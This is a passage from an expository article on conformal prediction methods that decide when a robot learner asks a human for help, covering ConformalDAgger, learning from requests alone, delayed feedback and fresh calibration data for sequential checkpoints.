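Zhao and colleagues built the update into a robot learner called ConformalDAgger. It uses the width of the interval as its score instead of disagreement between policies, so it needs only one policy. It keeps a separate value of q for each direction of movement, so the interval can extend further on the side where the robot has been wrong. The robot asks for help when the interval's overall width exceeds a threshold.

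In the example with movement in one direction, suppose q starts at 0.010 on each side and the threshold on the interval's width is 0.06. Six unrequested corrections, all outside the interval on the same side, raise q on that side to 0.064. None of them counts as an error on the other side, so q there falls to 0.004. The total width is then 0.068, which is above the threshold, so the robot starts asking for help.

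Since q depends only on past errors, the interval at any given moment would be equally wide in every state. Recent errors, rather than an unfamiliar state, make the robot ask for help. It can therefore detect that an expert has changed the goal, even in familiar states, where an ensemble's policies would all agree on the old action. But it can't detect trouble in a new state until it has made errors there.

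In the simulated cup task, the expert moves the goal at round 5. ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action at up to 40 percent of steps when the goal moved and about 20 percent by the end. EnsembleDAgger's intervals, set at three standard deviations, missed it at 100 and 40 percent. ConformalDAgger's final error rate was still about double the 10 percent that the researchers aimed for in their other tests. LazyDAgger used more interventions than ConformalDAgger. When the expert never changed, or when only the robot's starting position did, ConformalDAgger performed about as well as the rival methods.

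They also trained a real arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard, starting from 50 demonstrations with straight strokes. The expert then switched to a zigzag. Over 25 attempts, ConformalDAgger triggered many more requests for help than it did with an expert who kept to straight strokes, while EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger triggered only slightly more. LazyDAgger's requests followed a pattern similar to ConformalDAgger's, but not consistently across attempts. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's robot made the clearest zigzag, and LazyDAgger's didn't learn the new stroke. The researchers judged the strokes by eye. The interface prompted the operator to step in at random 20 percent of the time, so the chance of an unrequested label was known, which it would not be if a supervisor stepped in at will.

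### The threshold that still has no guarantee

The bound in ConformalDAgger applies to q, which the algorithm updates so that the interval contains the expert's action at the target rate. It does not apply to the interval width that triggers a request, which stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues tuned this width by hand so that the robot made only a few requests before the expert changed.

When the researchers varied the width threshold, the robot asked for help far too often from the first round at 0.03, as EnsembleDAgger did at the same value. The error rate of the intervals varied fairly little between 0.03 and 0.15. At 0.18 and 0.21, the robot could fail to signal high uncertainty and depend on people stepping in unasked. The usable range was wider than EnsembleDAgger's on the same task, but the researchers still chose 0.06 based on the number of requests.

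Perfect coverage is therefore little help in predicting failures or workload. Suppose an interval 0.05 wide always contains the expert's action. With a width threshold of 0.06, the robot would never ask for help, although an error of 0.02 might be enough to knock the ring against the cylinder. A team with an intervention budget would still have to set the threshold using costs, a target rate or recorded failures, and changing it would also change which labels the robot gets.

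### Learning only from requests

ConformalDAgger relies on people sometimes stepping in without being asked. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. At each step, their learner either acts and gets no feedback or requests the correct answer. It makes these requests at random, at a rate fixed in advance, and uses each answer to calculate how every candidate threshold would have performed.

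Over T steps, the learner asks at a share T^(−1/3) of them. Coverage falls short of a chosen level by at most (2√ln M + 1)/T^(1/3) on average, where M is the number of candidate thresholds. With six thresholds, the cost and the protection are:

| Steps | Share of steps with a request | Largest expected shortfall in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 37 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 3.7 points |

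The request rate is therefore known from the start, unlike in most conformal methods. But these requests only calibrate the threshold. When the learner returns several possible actions, a robot would still need a person to choose among them, and the method doesn't limit how often that happens. Skalse and colleagues also proved that a cleverer way of choosing when to ask can't improve the guarantee in the worst case.

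For robots, the main obstacle is the assumption that the sequence of situations is fixed before the learner starts. The sequence can be arbitrarily adversarial, but it can't depend on what the learner does. This assumption fits the paper's experiments, which used images and prompts sent to a language model, but it fails for a robot whose actions change what it faces next, such as one that knocks over the cup it was meant to pick up.

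Outcomes can also arrive late, as when a customer finds a badly packed item days later. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, studied a system that can follow only a limited number of pending outcomes. It chooses which ones to follow partly at random and gives more weight to those it was less likely to see. The expected average loss still approaches its limit, but more slowly if the system can follow fewer outcomes. The number it must follow to match a system with unlimited capacity grows only logarithmically with the length of the deployment. For a deployment of 100,000 steps with outcomes up to 100 steps late, that number is on the order of 7. The limit can apply to any loss between 0 and 1, not only to coverage.

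### Fresh calibration data for each checkpoint

A robot may pass several checkpoints in an episode, such as one each before grasping, lifting and inserting an object. The threshold at each checkpoint determines which episodes reach the next one without a request. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of repeated selection in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, though for stock levels in a supply chain rather than for robots.

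Reusing the same calibration data at every checkpoint can break the rank-based proof. The calibration episodes were used to set the first threshold and, if the designer refits the score afterwards, to shape the second score as well. The new episode was used for neither, so it is no longer interchangeable with them. Yang and colleagues calculated that if 49 of 99 calibration episodes influenced the refitted score, a threshold meant to let through 90 percent of new episodes could let through as few as 41 in 51, or about 80 percent.

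Their remedy is to split the calibration data into separate parts:

1. Use the first part to set the threshold for the first checkpoint.
2. Refit the score for the second checkpoint, if desired, using anything learned so far.
3. Take the second part, keep only the episodes that pass the first threshold, and rank their scores to set the second threshold.
4. Repeat with a new part for each later checkpoint.

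If each checkpoint lets through at least 95 percent of the successful episodes that reach it, at least 0.95³, or about 86 percent, of successes pass three checkpoints without a false alarm. Each threshold is finite only if at least 19 successful episodes reach its checkpoint, so the three parts need about 19, 20 and 21 episodes, or 60 in total, and more in case fewer get through than expected.

The number of successful episodes needed rises steeply with more checkpoints and a stricter limit on false alarms. To keep false alarms to 5 percent of successes over ten checkpoints, each checkpoint has to let through 99.5 percent. That takes 195 survivors per checkpoint and about 2,000 successful episodes overall, compared with 19 for a single threshold on each episode's highest score. If the designer fixes all the scores beforehand, a stricter rule for which episodes to keep makes it safe to reuse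 one set of episodes, and about 204 are enough. Fresh data are therefore worth collecting only if the designer needs to refit the scores between checkpoints.

When Yang and colleagues divided 300 calibration cases among ten stages, at least one threshold was infinite in 33 of 50 trials with refitted scores. A robot with an infinite threshold at a stage would never ask for help there. The method also doesn't handle changing conditions. On bike-rental data split by date, coverage was slightly below its target.

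For repeated requests, the larger limitation is that all the checkpoints belong to one episode whose course is already settled. An episode leaves the group of survivors once it has a request, so the guarantee covers only the first request, as do recordings made without human help. Yang and colleagues state that systems whose state carries over from one decision to the next need a different model. To calibrate a second request, a team would need episodes in which its intended threshold had triggered a first request and a person had answered it. The team would have to collect these episodes again if it changed the threshold or retrained the robot.
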